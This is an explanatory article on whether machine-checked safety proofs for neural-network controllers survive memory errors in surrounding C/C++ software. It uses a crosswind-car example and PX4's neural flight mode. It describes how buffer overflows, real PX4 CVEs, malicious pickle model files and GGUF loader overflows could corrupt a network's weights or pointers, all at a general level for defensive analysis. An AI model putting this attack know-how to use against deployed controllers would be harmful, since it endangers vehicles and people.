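# Whether safety proofs for learned controllers survive memory-unsafe software around them

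## What a safety proof for a learned controller assumes about the software around it

A learned controller is a trained neural network that steers a physical system such as a drone or a car. At regular intervals, it takes in sensor readings and returns a command, such as a change of speed. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026), a tutorial on checking these networks mathematically, reports that engineers already use them in autonomous vehicles, robotic manipulation and the regulation of power systems. The tutorial says mathematical checks are needed in safety-critical settings because testing alone cannot guarantee safety. Each test run covers only one of the infinitely many sequences of readings a controller could meet on a real road.

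A safety property is a statement that a system never reaches a given bad state, such as a car leaving the road. A safety proof is a mathematical proof, usually computer-checked, that a model of the system has this property under stated assumptions.

The proof's model and assumptions matter because a deployed network depends on other software. A parser turns the bytes of incoming sensor messages into data a program can use. An inference runtime loads the network's weights and computes its outputs. An operating system runs both. Programmers often write this software in C or C++, which do not stop a program from reading or writing memory it was never meant to access. One stray write can change a number that the proof treats as fixed. Whether the guarantee still holds after that write depends on what the proof covers.

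### How a proof divides the system

The narrowest kind of proof, called open-loop verification, covers only the network. It shows that every input in one range produces an output in another. Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024), in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, point out that this alone cannot establish safety, since it leaves out the feedback by which each command changes the next reading. Closed-loop verification includes this feedback. The common method, which *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (2026) describes, starts with a set of possible states and repeatedly passes the whole set through the controller and the physics, keeping a slightly enlarged outline of where the system can be.

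That method's guarantees usually cover seconds rather than minutes or hours, as Teuber and colleagues note, but a cruise control must stay safe for the whole trip. Exact verification methods can also be hard to scale to deeper networks and to systems with many state variables, according to *Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis* (2026).

A way round the time limit is to split the proof in two. Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice*, write the whole system as W(S(N)). N is the neural network. S is a model of the conventional software that calls the network and acts on its output. W is a model of the world in which the software operates. The aim is to prove a safety property Φ of the complete system, and the route goes through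 a specification ψ, a condition on the network alone. The proof then consists of two statements:

- ψ(N): the trained network meets the specification.
- For every function f, if ψ(f) holds, then Φ(W(S(f))) holds: any controller whatever that meets the specification keeps the system safe.

Put N in place of f, and Φ(W(S(N))) follows.

The split lets each half go to a tool that can handle it. An interactive theorem prover, a program that checks every step of a proof a person builds in it, works well for physics and induction but poorly for large networks. *Vehicle* (Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues, 2024) reports that the largest network verified entirely in such a prover had a few hundred neurons, whereas specialised solvers can verify properties of networks with up to millions of neurons. A solver called Marabou therefore proves ψ(N), a theorem prover handles the statement about every f, and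 Vehicle, a small specification language with its own compiler, translates ψ for both. Before Vehicle, researchers joined the two halves with pen and paper.

The 2026 paper applies the scheme to two systems. One is a medical device that doses the antibiotic vancomycin. Its network has five inputs and two hidden layers, and the safety property is that the drug's concentration never exceeds a safe limit. The other is a car in a crosswind, an example small enough to work through by hand.

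### The crosswind car

In 1990, Robert Boyer, Milton Green and J Moore described a car driving along a straight road in a varying crosswind in *The use of a formal simulator to verify a simple real time control program*. Their controller was an ordinary program that used whole numbers, and they proved that the car never gets more than three units from its course. Daggitt and colleagues replaced the controller with a neural network and made the sensor imperfect. The road is 6 units wide, so the car must stay between −3 and 3, with the centre line at 0. They proved that the car never leaves the road if the wind shifts by no more than 1 per time step and the sensor is never off by more than 0.25.

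Four rules describe one time step. A prime marks the new value, and c is the controller.

- wind′ = wind + shift
- position′ = position + velocity + wind′
- reading′ = position′ + sensor error
- velocity′ = velocity + c(reading′, reading)

The controller thus receives two numbers, the current reading x0 and the previous reading x1, and returns a change in sideways velocity. The specification ψ is that, whenever both readings are at most 3.25 in size,

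|c(x0, x1) + 2·x0 − x1| < 1.25.

The odd-looking constants come out of a short calculation. Write d for the quantity between the bars, so that the controller's output is −2·x0 + x1 + d and ψ keeps d below 1.25 in size. Substitute this output into the four rules, and the old positions and velocities all cancel. What remains is

next position = wind shift + d − 2 × (current sensor error) + (previous sensor error).

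The wind shift is at most 1 in size, the term d is below 1.25, twice the current sensor error is at most 0.5, and the previous error is at most 0.25. These limits add up to 3, and because d is strictly below its limit, the next position is strictly inside the road. The next reading is then below 3.25 in size, which is the range in which ψ applies, so the argument repeats at every later step. The proof therefore avoids the time limit and covers drives of any length without simulating them.

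The simplest controller that meets ψ is c = −2·x0 + x1, for which d is always 0. In this example, the car starts at rest on the centre line in still air. The wind rises to 1 at the first step and stays there, and there is no sensor error.

| Step | Wind | Position | Output of c | New velocity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 + 0 + 1 = 1 | −2·1 + 0 = −2 | −2 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 − 2 + 1 = 0 | −2·0 + 1 = 1 | −1 |
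| 3 | 1 | 0 − 1 + 1 = 0 | −2·0 + 0 = 0 | −1 |

The car's positions are 1, 0, 0. The wind pushes it one unit off course, the controller brings it back, and from then on the car's own velocity of −1 balances the wind.

### The model of the software is not the software

In this proof the whole of S amounts to the last of the four rules: add the controller's output to the velocity. A real car has thousands of lines of code in that place. Some of it receives a message from the sensor and converts it to a number. Other code loads the weights from a file, multiplies and adds them, and copies the result to the motor. In the model all this shrinks to applying a function to two arguments. A mathematical function has no memory addresses and no neighbours, and it is the same function at step one million as at step one. No line of the proof shows that the weight −2 stays −2, because the model contains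 nothing that could change it. (The model also computes with exact numbers where a program rounds, which is a separate gap.)

Everything that must work correctly for the proof to hold of the real system, but that nobody has proved, is the trusted base. Ringer, Sergey and colleagues (2020), in *QED at Large*, a survey of verified software, trace the idea to work by Rushby on computer security in 1981: the security of a whole system can rest on a subset of its components, provided that those components behave as expected. For verified software, correctness takes the place of security. The survey also gives a division by Kumar of what the trusted base contains, and the crosswind car has something under each of his headings:

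- Formal models of parts of the system. Here these are the four rules. If real wind can shift by 2 in one time step, the theorem is about some other road.
- Components that have no formal model. These are the parser, the inference runtime, the operating system, the compiler, and anything else that shares the machine.
- Tools that check the proof. These are the theorem prover, Marabou and the Vehicle compiler.

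The theorem prover never examines the network. Vehicle's user tutorial, *Exporting to Agda*, shows a file for the theorem prover Agda in which the controller is a postulate with a type but no definition, and the statement that it meets ψ rests on Vehicle's record of the solver's result. Daggitt and colleagues accept that this adds the Vehicle compiler to the trusted base, but they argue that the risk is low because the language is deliberately small. They also expect solvers to eventually produce proofs that a theorem prover can check, which would remove much of the need to trust the tools.

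Even a perfect proof checker would not prevent memory errors in the parser, because they arise among the components without a formal model. Vehicle does keep a hash of the network file, a short fingerprint that changes if the file changes, and Agda and Rocq can check this hash when they recheck the proof. The hash ties the theorem to a file on a developer's disk, but not to the copy of the weights in the memory of a moving car.

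The proof boundary separates code that a proof covers from code that people only assume to be correct. For the crosswind car, no running code falls inside the boundary. One half of the proof covers a set of numbers in a file, and the other covers a few equations. This scope fits the work's aim, which was to join proofs about networks to proofs about physics. But anyone who applies the theorem to a real vehicle must also assume that the vehicle behaves as W(S(N)), which the theorem does not state.

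### Memory errors and why C and C++ allow them

A memory error occurs when a program reads or writes outside the memory it was meant to use, or in memory it has already released. A 2023 report from an advisory committee to the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) calls the first kind spatial and the second temporal.

The standard spatial error is the buffer overflow. Suppose a program has a buffer for eight numbers from an incoming message, and the controller's weights sit directly after it in memory. If a malformed message contains nine numbers and the program doesn't check the length, it writes the ninth number past the end of the buffer, onto the first weight. The standard temporal error is use after release. The program releases a buffer, and the memory allocator gives the same addresses to the array of weights. Another function still holds the old address and writes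 a timestamp there. The processor carries out both writes as ordinary stores to memory.

C and C++ permit this by design. They give programmers great freedom over memory and, as the US National Security Agency's *Software Memory Safety* (2023) explains, leave the necessary checks to them. Checking the bounds of every array access takes time, which is one reason programmers who need speed avoid languages that do it automatically. Software written in a language that does not rule out memory errors is memory-unsafe, even if no one has found an error in it. The NSA guidance also cites a figure Microsoft presented in 2019, that memory errors accounted for 70 percent of the company's vulnerabilities from 2006 to 2018. Google found a similar share in its Chrome browser. CISA's *Secure by Design Alert* still describes buffer overflows as a prevalent class of defect.

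A memory error is a problem for a safety proof mainly because of what can follow from it. Azevedo de Amorim, Hriţcu and Pierce (2017), in *The Meaning of Memory Safety*, observe that Java programs also make mistakes with arrays, but the result is sensible and predictable. In C, the result depends on low-level details that nobody can determine from the source code, such as where the compiler placed data in memory.

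Their paper defines memory safety by the reasoning it permits, which is the reasoning that W(S(N)) needs. Their example is a program that decodes JPEG images and also manages a window on the screen. If the decoder is memory safe and holds no reference to the window, anyone reasoning about the window can ignore the decoder. It can reach only memory to which it holds a reference, so it cannot affect the window, however buggy its image handling is. If the decoder is not memory safe, a simple overflow may be enough to alter the window. The paper proves a noninterference theorem for a small idealised language. If the same code runs twice with different contents in the memory it cannot reach, then either both runs go on forever, both stop with an error, or both finish and leave the unreachable memory unchanged.

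A safety proof for a learned controller ignores the parser for sensor messages completely. This is justified only if the parser cannot corrupt the controller's weights. One way to ensure that is to prove, access by access, that the parser's code stays within its own buffers, which is possible for C but laborious. Another is to use a language or mechanism that enforces the limit whatever the code does. Without either, the parser is effectively part of the controller, since its bugs can change what the controller computes.

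### The same car with one damaged weight

Now suppose a stray write changes the weight −2 to 0 at the start of the same drive. The controller then computes c = 0·x0 + x1, so it returns the previous reading and ignores the current one. The wind again rises to 1 and stays there.

At step one the car moves to 1. The previous reading was 0, so the output is 0 and the velocity stays at 0. At step two the wind carries the car to 2, and the controller adds the previous reading, 1, to the velocity, in the direction of the wind. At step three the position is 2 + 1 + 1 = 4, which is off the road, and it keeps doubling with each step.

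The mathematics is still correct. The trained network N is a fixed function, so it still meets ψ, and every function that meets ψ still keeps the car on the road. But the damaged weight means the car is running a different function, which does not meet ψ. With that weight, the quantity that ψ limits becomes |x1 + 2·x0 − x1| = |2·x0|. At the first step x0 is 1, so the value is 2, which exceeds the limit of 1.25. The theorem therefore does not apply to this car, and the car leaving the road does not contradict it.

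A theorem prover catches a bad controller when the fault is inside the model. The documentation of Imandra, an automated reasoning system, reworks the 1990 version of the problem and then swaps in a deliberately flawed controller. Imandra refutes the safety theorem and returns a counterexample in which the wind increases three times in a row. A stray write after deployment does not change the model, so rerunning the prover would only confirm the theorem for the original controller again.

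Different stray writes break different premises, and the car's path may not show which one was broken. In the table below, the wind is 1 at every step.

| What the memory error changes | Positions | Premise that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1, 0, 0, 0 | None |
| The weight −2 becomes 0 | 1, 2, 4, 8 | The running controller meets ψ |
| The stored readings stay at 0 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | The sensor is off by at most 0.25 |
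| The output becomes 0 on its way to the motor | 1, 2, 3, 4 | The software adds the controller's output to the velocity |

When the readings freeze, the network is intact and outputs the correct action for the readings it receives, which place the car in the middle of the road. The effect is a sensor error of −1, then −2, then −3. When the output changes to 0 on its way to the motor, the network and the readings are both correct, but the software no longer matches S. So intact weights are not enough for the proof to apply.

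The guarantee can survive some changes to the weights. Any value of the first weight between about −2.38 and −1.62 satisfies ψ, so a write that changes −2 to −1.9 preserves the guarantee. At −1.6 the specification fails, but the car still never gets further than 2.75 from the centre line, which is possible because ψ is sufficient but not necessary for safety. A flipped sign changes −2 to 2 and puts the car at 4 by the second step. Which of these changes a memory error produces depends on chance or on someone's intent.

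### Crash, silent corruption and control by an attacker

Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA and FBI Warn Against Buffer Overflow Vulnerabilities* lists data corruption, crashes and unauthorised code execution as the risks of an overflow. Each damages a safety argument differently, and a system can withstand one but have no defence against another.

A crash typically happens when a stray access hits an address that the program isn't allowed to use, and the operating system stops the program. This breaks any property that depends on a command arriving at every interval. Suppose that the crosswind car keeps its last velocity when its controller crashes. If the crash comes right after the first step, that velocity is −2 against a wind of 1, and the car drifts across the road and off the far side at step six. If the crash comes later, when the velocity balances the wind, the car stays in place until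 the wind changes. If the wind then shifts by 1, the car leaves the road in four steps.

Whether a software crash matters therefore depends on whether the system has a safe fallback when no command comes. Teuber and colleagues use the example of a car with adaptive cruise control that must not hit the car in front. Their model requires the controller to run at least every T seconds, and a software crash breaks that requirement. But constant braking is always safe in the model, so a car that brakes when commands stop would still satisfy the safety property. Similarly, if a crash stops the vancomycin device from giving doses, the concentration stays under its limit. The patient may go untreated, but the proof does not cover treatment failure. Properties of the commands themselves, such as "no command exceeds 2 in size", also survive a crash, because no commands are sent.

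Memory safety alone does not prevent this effect. In the language that Azevedo de Amorim and colleagues study, an invalid memory access stops execution with an error, which in a controller is a crash. Their noninterference theorem also assumes that memory never runs out. The NSA lists memory leaks, in which a program keeps claiming memory without releasing it, as a memory safety issue. A leak can slow a program down long before the program stops, and a late command violates the T-second requirement just as a missing one does.

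In silent corruption, as with the damaged weight, the program keeps running and sends commands on time, but some of the values are wrong. This breaks properties about values, namely ψ and limits on the output, and through them the safety of the whole system. Properties about timing still hold, so a check that the controller is running and on time will pass. At step one the damaged controller returns 0, which is an ordinary command. In the dosing device, the same kind of error could make the next dose wrong, and the fallback that makes a crash tolerable would not start because the program has not crashed.

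Accidental corruption is at least untargeted, so some stray writes land on memory that the program never uses again, and others change a weight by an amount that ψ tolerates. An engineer might try to estimate how often such writes cause harm.

An attacker makes such estimates worthless. According to the NSA, the attacker usually feeds a program many generated inputs until one crashes it, studies the code to learn why, and works out what a specially crafted input could do instead. In the worst case, that input gives the attacker control of the system running the program. *SoK*, a survey of memory attacks by Szekeres, Payer and colleagues, describes the usual means as hijacking the program's control flow, in which the attacker changes which instructions the program executes next, for instance by overwriting the address to which a function is about to return. From then on, the attacker's choices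 replace S, and N runs only if the attacker lets it.

With that degree of control, no property that depends on the program's own code is safe. An attacker can overwrite any check in the same address space, the range of memory that a piece of running code can reach, along with the thing it checks. A crude limit enforced elsewhere may hold but still fail to keep the car near the centre line. If the crosswind car is at rest on that line in still air, and its motor rejects any change of velocity greater than 2, the attacker can send a single change of 1 followed by zeros. The car then moves to 1, 2, 3 and 4, although each command is smaller in magnitude than the −2 that the intact controller issued.

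## Tracing which code can overwrite the controller

A stray write can damage a controller only if the code that makes it can reach the controller's memory. Anyone who wants to rely on a safety proof therefore has to find out which code that is on the actual machine. The work has three steps:

1. List every value that the proof treats as fixed or as correctly passed on. For a neural network, these are the weights, the inputs, the intermediate results, the outputs and the code pointers, which are addresses in memory that tell the processor which instructions to run next.
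2. Find out where each value sits and how long it stays there.
3. List all the code that is able to write to those places, including code that has no reason to.

The result is a list of the code that can overwrite the controller. All the code from step three belongs to the trusted base, even if it has little to do with control, until either someone proves that it stays within its own memory or some mechanism keeps it there.

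### The neural flight mode of PX4

PX4 is an open-source autopilot that runs on a drone's flight controller, a small circuit board with a microcontroller. It normally uses a chain of conventional controllers for position, velocity, attitude and rotation. In *A Neural Network Mode for PX4 on Embedded Flight Controllers*, Hegre, Rehberg and colleagues (2025) added a flight mode in which a single neural network replaces the chain and sets the motors directly. They trained the network in a simulator and flew it on a 1.2 kg quadcopter, which followed a square path much as it had in simulation.

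Their paper contains no safety proof, and PX4's guide to the module, *Neural Networks*, marks it as experimental. But the network is small and the code is public, so it is a good case for working out what a proof about such a network would depend on.

The network has 15 inputs: three numbers for the distance to the target, six for the drone's orientation, three for its velocity and three for its rate of rotation. Two hidden layers of 64 and 32 neurons follow, and then four outputs, one for each motor. Each neuron has a weight for every number that comes in, plus one bias:

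- First hidden layer: 15 × 64 + 64 = 1,024
- Second hidden layer: 64 × 32 + 32 = 2,080
- Output layer: 32 × 4 + 4 = 132

That makes 3,236 parameters. As 32-bit numbers, they take up 12,944 bytes on a chip with 2 MB of flash memory and 1 MB of RAM.

PX4 runs the network each time a new angular velocity measurement arrives, 650 times a second, or once every 1,538 microseconds. Hegre and colleagues measured 93.4 microseconds for the network alone and 137.6 for the whole control loop, so the controller occupies the processor about 9 percent of the time. The rest of the time, its data stays in memory while the processor is idle or runs other code.

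The data travels over uORB, PX4's internal message system, in which modules publish messages on named topics that other modules subscribe to. The neural module collects the drone's state from several topics, converts it to the coordinates used in training, runs the network, rescales its four outputs and publishes them on a topic named ActuatorMotors. In the test flights, an external motion capture system tracked the drone's position, and a second onboard computer relayed the measurements to the flight controller.

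### Whether the weights sit in read-only flash

A microcontroller keeps its variables in RAM, where any store instruction can change them, and its program in flash memory, which an ordinary stray write cannot change. The weights, the most obvious entry in the inventory, are therefore safe from most memory errors if they stay in flash.

According to PX4's *TensorFlow Lite Micro (TFLM)*, a developer converts the trained network to a compact file, turns that file into a C array with the command-line tool xxd, and pastes the numbers into the source file control_net.cpp. The compiler builds the array into the firmware, so PX4 has no model file to load in flight. Flash therefore holds a copy of the weights, but the running program does not necessarily read that copy.

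If the source code declares the weight array "const", the linker can leave it in flash, and the program reads it there. Without "const", the program is allowed to change the array, so the linker reserves space for it in RAM. The start-up code copies the weights into that space, and the network runs on the copy.

The xxd tool does not add "const" itself. AOMedia, a consortium that develops video formats, includes a network in its software the same way, and a comment in its code lists changing the declaration to "const" as a separate step. The *MCUXpresso SDK Documentation* from NXP, a microcontroller maker, includes the same manual step. PX4's guide tells developers to replace only the numbers, so whether the network is "const" depends on the existing declaration in control_net.cpp, which the guide does not reproduce. The published memory figures do not settle it either, because Hegre and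 colleagues write that the network fits in the 50 kB of RAM available on the board, while PX4 counts roughly 50 kB for the module against the board's flash.

An engineer can check where a particular build stores the weights by looking up their array in the linker's map file, which lists the address of every variable. On the STM32F407, a chip from the same family as the one in the test drone, flash starts at 0x08000000 and the main block of RAM at 0x20000000, so the address shows which memory holds the weights. Repeating the check for every release is worthwhile, because a developer who pastes in a new network along with xxd's own declaration would move the weights to RAM without changing anything a pilot could see.

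Flash is also not strictly read-only, because the chip can reprogram it with a specific sequence of commands, as it does during firmware updates. An accidental write will almost never produce this sequence, but an attacker who already runs code on the chip can issue it deliberately.

### What stays writable when the weights do not

Even if the weights are in flash, the network needs RAM to run, and how it uses that RAM depends on the inference runtime, TensorFlow Lite Micro (TFLM). *TensorFlow Lite Micro* (David, Duke and colleagues, 2020) describes this C++ library as an interpreter. Its code is the same for every network, and the model data determines at run time which operations it carries out and where it finds the parameters. Before the first run, the application gives the interpreter a block of RAM called the arena, and the interpreter reserves all the memory it needs from that block.

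According to TensorFlow's documentation, one end of the arena holds the working buffers for tensors, the arrays of numbers that pass between layers. Successive layers reuse these buffers to save space. The other end holds records that last as long as the interpreter. Each tensor has a record with its type, dimensions and a pointer to its data, and each operation has its own record. The weights stay in the model array rather than being copied into the arena, and their records point back to that array.

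The interpreter therefore reaches read-only weights through writable pointers. If a stray write changes the pointer for the first layer, the interpreter multiplies the drone's state by whatever lies at the new address. The weights in flash are unchanged, so a checksum over them would still pass, but the drone is flying with a different function from the one in the proof. These records are small. In TensorFlow's sample log for a test model, 15 tensor records take up 360 bytes and seven operation records take up 392.

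The operation records also lead to the code pointers. In an older version of TensorFlow's source code, each record holds the address of a registration, a structure that points to the functions for that operation. A wrong address sends the processor to the wrong instructions. An accidental error of this kind usually crashes the program, but an attacker can use one to hijack the program's control flow.

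With the weights in flash, the inventory for the neural mode looks like this:

| Value | Where it sits | How long a wrong value lasts | Premise that fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,236 weights and biases | Model array in flash | An ordinary stray write cannot change them | None |
| Pointers to the weights | Arena, in RAM | Until the interpreter restarts | The running controller meets its specification |
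| Pointers to the code for each operation | Arena, in RAM | Until the interpreter restarts | The running controller meets its specification |
| 15 inputs | uORB messages, then the arena | Until the next measurement | The sensor error stays within its limit |
| 96 intermediate results | Arena, in RAM | At most one run | The running controller meets its specification |
| 4 outputs | Arena, then a uORB message | Until the next command | The software passes on the controller's output |

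The third column matters for judging accidents. The network recomputes its intermediate results on every run, so a stray write to them has no effect between runs and spoils only one command if it lands during the 93.4 microseconds of a run. By contrast, a wrong pointer spoils every command until the interpreter restarts.

Correct code can also make stray writes if it uses a wrong pointer. As PX4 describes, the neural module keeps a pointer to the input tensor and writes the 15 inputs through it before each run. If that pointer changes, the module will write 15 numbers to the wrong place 650 times a second, overwriting whatever another component keeps there.

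Some values the proof depends on are stored outside the network. The target position arrives in a message. A user can adjust the thrust coefficient that scales the outputs, so it has to be in writable memory. PX4's *Neural Network Module* describes another such value, the flight mode. The module controls the drone only while a field in the vehicle's status message matches the module's own number. It also switches off PX4's conventional control allocation so that two modules don't command the motors at once. If any of these settings changes, the network no longer flies the drone as the proof describes, even though the network itself is intact.

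### Which code can write there

On flight controllers, PX4 runs on NuttX, a small open-source operating system. NuttX's guide for Linux programmers describes three ways to build it:

- In a flat build, the operating system and all applications form one program in one address space, without protection. They share one set of global variables and one heap, the pool from which code requests memory while it runs.
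- In a protected build, the kernel and the applications are two separate programs. A memory protection unit, a part of the chip that blocks access to chosen address ranges, keeps application code out of the kernel's memory.
- In a kernel build, each application has its own address space, as on Linux. This needs a memory management unit, which translates addresses and which most small microcontrollers lack.

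In a flat build, every component can access every other, according to NuttX's guide to the protected build. The flat build is by far the most common kind and is the default for PX4. As of 2024, PX4's build options set no default value for memory protection, so it is off unless a board's configuration turns it on. *Enabling Security on the Edge* (Ferraro, Bastoni and colleagues, 2025) confirms that PX4 on NuttX runs network code, drivers and the code that drives the motors without isolation.

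Anyone with a particular board can also check this by looking for CONFIG_BUILD_FLAT or CONFIG_BUILD_PROTECTED in the board's NuttX configuration. PX4's *NuttX Board Porting Guide* gives the location of the configuration files. The test drone's Cortex-M7 chip has no memory management unit, so it cannot use the kernel build.

In a flat build, the answer to step three is therefore all of the code. Every driver, the logging code, the radio parser, the C library, NuttX and TFLM itself can write to the arena. Some hardware can too, since a peripheral with direct memory access writes incoming data to whatever address its driver gave it. Code can also interfere without any memory error, by publishing its own message on the ActuatorMotors topic.

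Switching to the protected build would shorten the list of code that can overwrite the controller, but less than the build's name suggests. NuttX's *Memory Configurations* points out that the address space inside each of the two programs is still flat. If the radio parser and the neural module both run as applications, nothing separates their memory. Separating them would require a kernel that gives each component its own memory. The protected build also produces a larger firmware image, and many PX4 boards have little flash to spare.

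NTNU ARL, the Norwegian robotics laboratory that built the test drone, offers ready-made configurations for the neural mode that leave out other PX4 modules so that the firmware fits in flash. PX4's guide suggests dropping the modules for rovers, fixed-wing aircraft and underwater vehicles. Leaving out modules is also the easiest way to shorten the inventory, because code that isn't in the firmware can't overwrite anything.

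### How an unchecked length becomes a write out of bounds

Messages often include their length in a header so the receiver knows where they end. If a parser copies that many bytes into a 64-byte buffer, a header that gives a length of 70 causes a buffer overflow, and the last six bytes overwrite whatever variables the linker placed after the buffer. Checking that the length is at most 64 before copying would prevent this.

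The drone autopilot software PX4 had a buffer overflow in its parser for CRSF, a protocol that radio receivers use to pass a pilot's commands to the flight controller. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-32706 Detail* (2026), an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, the parser accepted oversized packets and copied them into a fixed 64-byte global buffer without checking their size. The documented effects are memory corruption and a crash of PX4. The flaw affects only drones with this parser enabled on a serial port, and version 1.17.0-rc2 fixes it.

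It was the second such error in the same parser. *CVE-2023-47625*, from the security company Tenable, records an earlier overflow of a global buffer, which developers fixed in version 1.14.0. In that case the parser did check the size, but the check was wrong. Fixing a reported overflow evidently does not show that a parser has no others.

Code can also fail to check a length when no field states it, as with text in C, which continues until a byte that marks its end. NVD's *CVE-2026-32743 Detail* describes such a flaw in the code that answers requests for flight logs over MAVLink, the protocol between a drone and its ground station. The code reads file paths from a list into a 60-byte buffer without setting a maximum width, so a longer path runs past the end. The documented effect is that the MAVLink task crashes and the drone loses telemetry and the ability to receive commands. Version 1.17.0-rc2,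 which repaired the radio parser, still has this flaw, and a later change removes it. PX4's guide lists the neural mode for version 1.17 as well.

The path comes from a file on the drone's own storage, not directly from a radio packet, so an inventory of only the outward-facing code would have missed it. Internal messages need the same attention. PX4's guide to the neural module warns developers to set two fields of a reply message to zero, one of them a count of events, because failing to do so can cause a segmentation fault (a crash from an invalid memory access). Presumably the code that receives the reply uses the count without checking it, much as the radio parser did with the size of a packet.

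### What these flaws could mean for the network

Neither of the two 2026 database entries mentions the neural mode. We infer from the shared address space that such a flaw could corrupt the network, but the strength of that inference depends on the details of a particular build.

The radio parser's buffer is a global variable, so an overflow would overwrite neighbouring global variables. These may include the arena, which applications commonly reserve as a static array. The linker may also have put the arena many kilobytes away, too far for an oversized packet to reach, and the map file shows the distance. Even then, the overflow may change a pointer or length that belongs to a neighbouring component. That component's next write can then go anywhere in RAM, because a flat build has nothing to stop it.

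Severity scores don't show which code can overwrite the controller either. OSV's *CVE-2026-32706* (2026), an entry in an open vulnerability database, rates the radio flaw at 7.1 out of 10, with a high impact on availability and a low one on integrity. OSV's *CVE-2026-32743* (2026) rates the path flaw at 6.5, with an impact on availability alone. These scores fit the documented crashes, but they rate the flaws in PX4 generally and don't limit what a write can reach in a particular build. Ferraro and colleagues judge the general danger to be greater, writing that a buffer overflow in the network code of such a system could let an attacker take full control of a drone.

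For the path flaw, the documented crash would be harmful enough on its own. If the external position measurements reach the flight controller through the MAVLink task, they stop when the task crashes. The neural network would keep running 650 times a second on a worsening position estimate, because its trigger is angular velocity, which the drone measures on board. This resembles the crosswind car with frozen readings, whose controller responded correctly to a wrong position. PX4 has safety checks that may detect the lost position, but a safety argument that relied on them would need to include them in the proof or the trusted base.

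An engineer doesn't have to demonstrate an attack before adding the radio parser to the inventory, because in a flat build nothing protects the controller from memory errors in the parser.

### When the weights come from a file

David and colleagues deliberately left file loading, and the large parser it requires, out of TFLM. Larger computers, such as those in cars, more often load a network from a file when the program starts. Whoever supplies that file supplies input to the code that sets the weights, so the loader belongs in the inventory of code that can overwrite the controller.

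Some file formats allow a file to run code by design. The best known is pickle, Python's standard way of saving objects. *PICKLEBALL* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a pickle file as a sequence of instructions for a small virtual machine. These instructions can import and call almost any Python function, so an attacker needs no memory error. A malicious file can call a function that runs system commands. The paper reports pickle files in 44.9 percent of the popular model repositories on Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing models.

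This can affect even a drone that never loads a file in flight. The PX4 network starts in PyTorch, a Python library that saves models with pickle, and a script converts it for TFLM. If a team starts with a network that someone else trained, opening its file may run code on the computer that builds the firmware. That code could change the weights, the compiler or the flight software before anything reaches the drone, so the build computer belongs in the inventory too.

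Each defence against malicious model files has gaps. Scanners look for known dangerous functions and miss some malicious files. PyTorch's restricted loader permits only functions on a fixed list. Kellas and colleagues found that 15.4 percent of 1,426 repositories contained a model that this loader refuses to load, which gives people a reason to turn the restriction off. Their tool, PickleBall, analyses the source code of a machine learning library to work out which functions its models need, and allows only those. In their tests it blocked all 84 malicious models and loaded 79.8 percent of 252 harmless ones.

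Replacing pickle with a format that stores only data does not always stop a model file from running code. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2025) examined loaders that advertise security and can restore a complete model. It found six previously unknown flaws that let a file run arbitrary code, including flaws in the "safe mode" of the Keras library. The paper attributes these flaws to how much a file may describe. If a file can specify any kind of layer, including custom ones, the loader has to find and run the matching code, and an attacker can try to influence which code it selects.

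When a file contains only weights, the loader has much less to do, because the program already contains the network's structure. Keeping the structure in the program is inconvenient for most users, but not for a controller with a safety proof, since the proof applies to one fixed structure anyway. SafeTensors is a format of this kind, and Kellas and colleagues report that it has been through independent security audits.

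Even a file of plain numbers, with no code in it, can cause a memory error in a loader written in C or C++. GGUF, a format for running language models efficiently, gives the number of tensors and the lengths of names and arrays at the start of the file, and a loader uses these to decide how much memory to request. Suppose the file lists 1,073,741,825 numbers of four bytes each. They need 4,294,967,300 bytes, but a 32-bit variable wraps around to zero at 4,294,967,296. A loader that computes the size in 32 bits will therefore request only 4 bytes, then copy in far more and write out of bounds. In 2024, researchers at Databricks reported several overflows caused by unchecked counts and lengths in the GGUF loader of ggml, a C library for running models.

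It is harder to say how often this happens with controllers than with language models. *Demystifying LLM Supply Chain Vulnerabilities in the Wild* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) classified 529 published vulnerabilities in software for language models and attributed 54 of them to the mishandling of resources such as model files, prompt templates and datasets. The most common cause in that group was insecure loading of models, and the paper lists memory corruption among the risks.

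### Compiling the weights in, stricter formats and proved parsers

The three main remedies remove different entries from the inventory. Building the weights into the firmware, as PX4 does, removes the file and its loader from the flying drone but leaves the interpreter and its writable pointers. NuttX's *tflite-micro TensorFlow Lite Micro* recommends building in the weights for all programs on real devices.

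A compiler can go further and turn the network itself into code. *MicroFlow* (2024) does this for small networks in Rust, a language designed to rule out most memory errors. The generated program needs no interpreter because the compiler fixes the operations and their order in advance. For a small network that computes a sine curve, it used 5.3 kB of RAM on one board where TFLM needed 45.7 kB. The gap narrows for larger networks, whose weights take up most of the space. For the inventory, the main gain is that the network's structure moves from records in RAM to instructions in flash.

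David and colleagues chose an interpreter because it lets developers update a network in the field without replacing the program, and because several networks can share the same code. They also found that interpretation slows the program only slightly, since nearly all the time goes into arithmetic. The case for easy updates is weaker when a controller has a safety proof, because new weights need a new proof, and a team that has to redo the proof can usually rebuild the firmware too. Digital signatures can control who may install that firmware.

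Where a system must load files, a strict format with a checker reduces the risk. NuttX's tool for testing networks on a desktop simulator runs a verifier on each file before using it, to confirm that its offsets and lengths are consistent. The tool also registers only the operations that the network needs. This protects the interpreter from malformed files if the verifier is correct, so the verifier replaces the loader in the trusted base. It does not detect wrong weights in a well-formed file.

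Compiling in the weights and tightening the file format do not fix the radio parser, which a drone still needs to receive messages in flight. The remedy is a formally verified parser. EverParse, a tool from Microsoft Research, takes a description of a message format and generates C code to parse it. For the earlier example, the description would define a message as a length of at most 64, followed by that many bytes. EverParse also produces a proof, which the F* proof assistant checks, that the code never reads or writes outside the memory it was given, that its arithmetic does not wrap around, and that it accepts exactly the messages that fit the description. Microsoft uses such parsers in the network switch of its Hyper-V virtualisation software, which handles packets from untrusted virtual machines.

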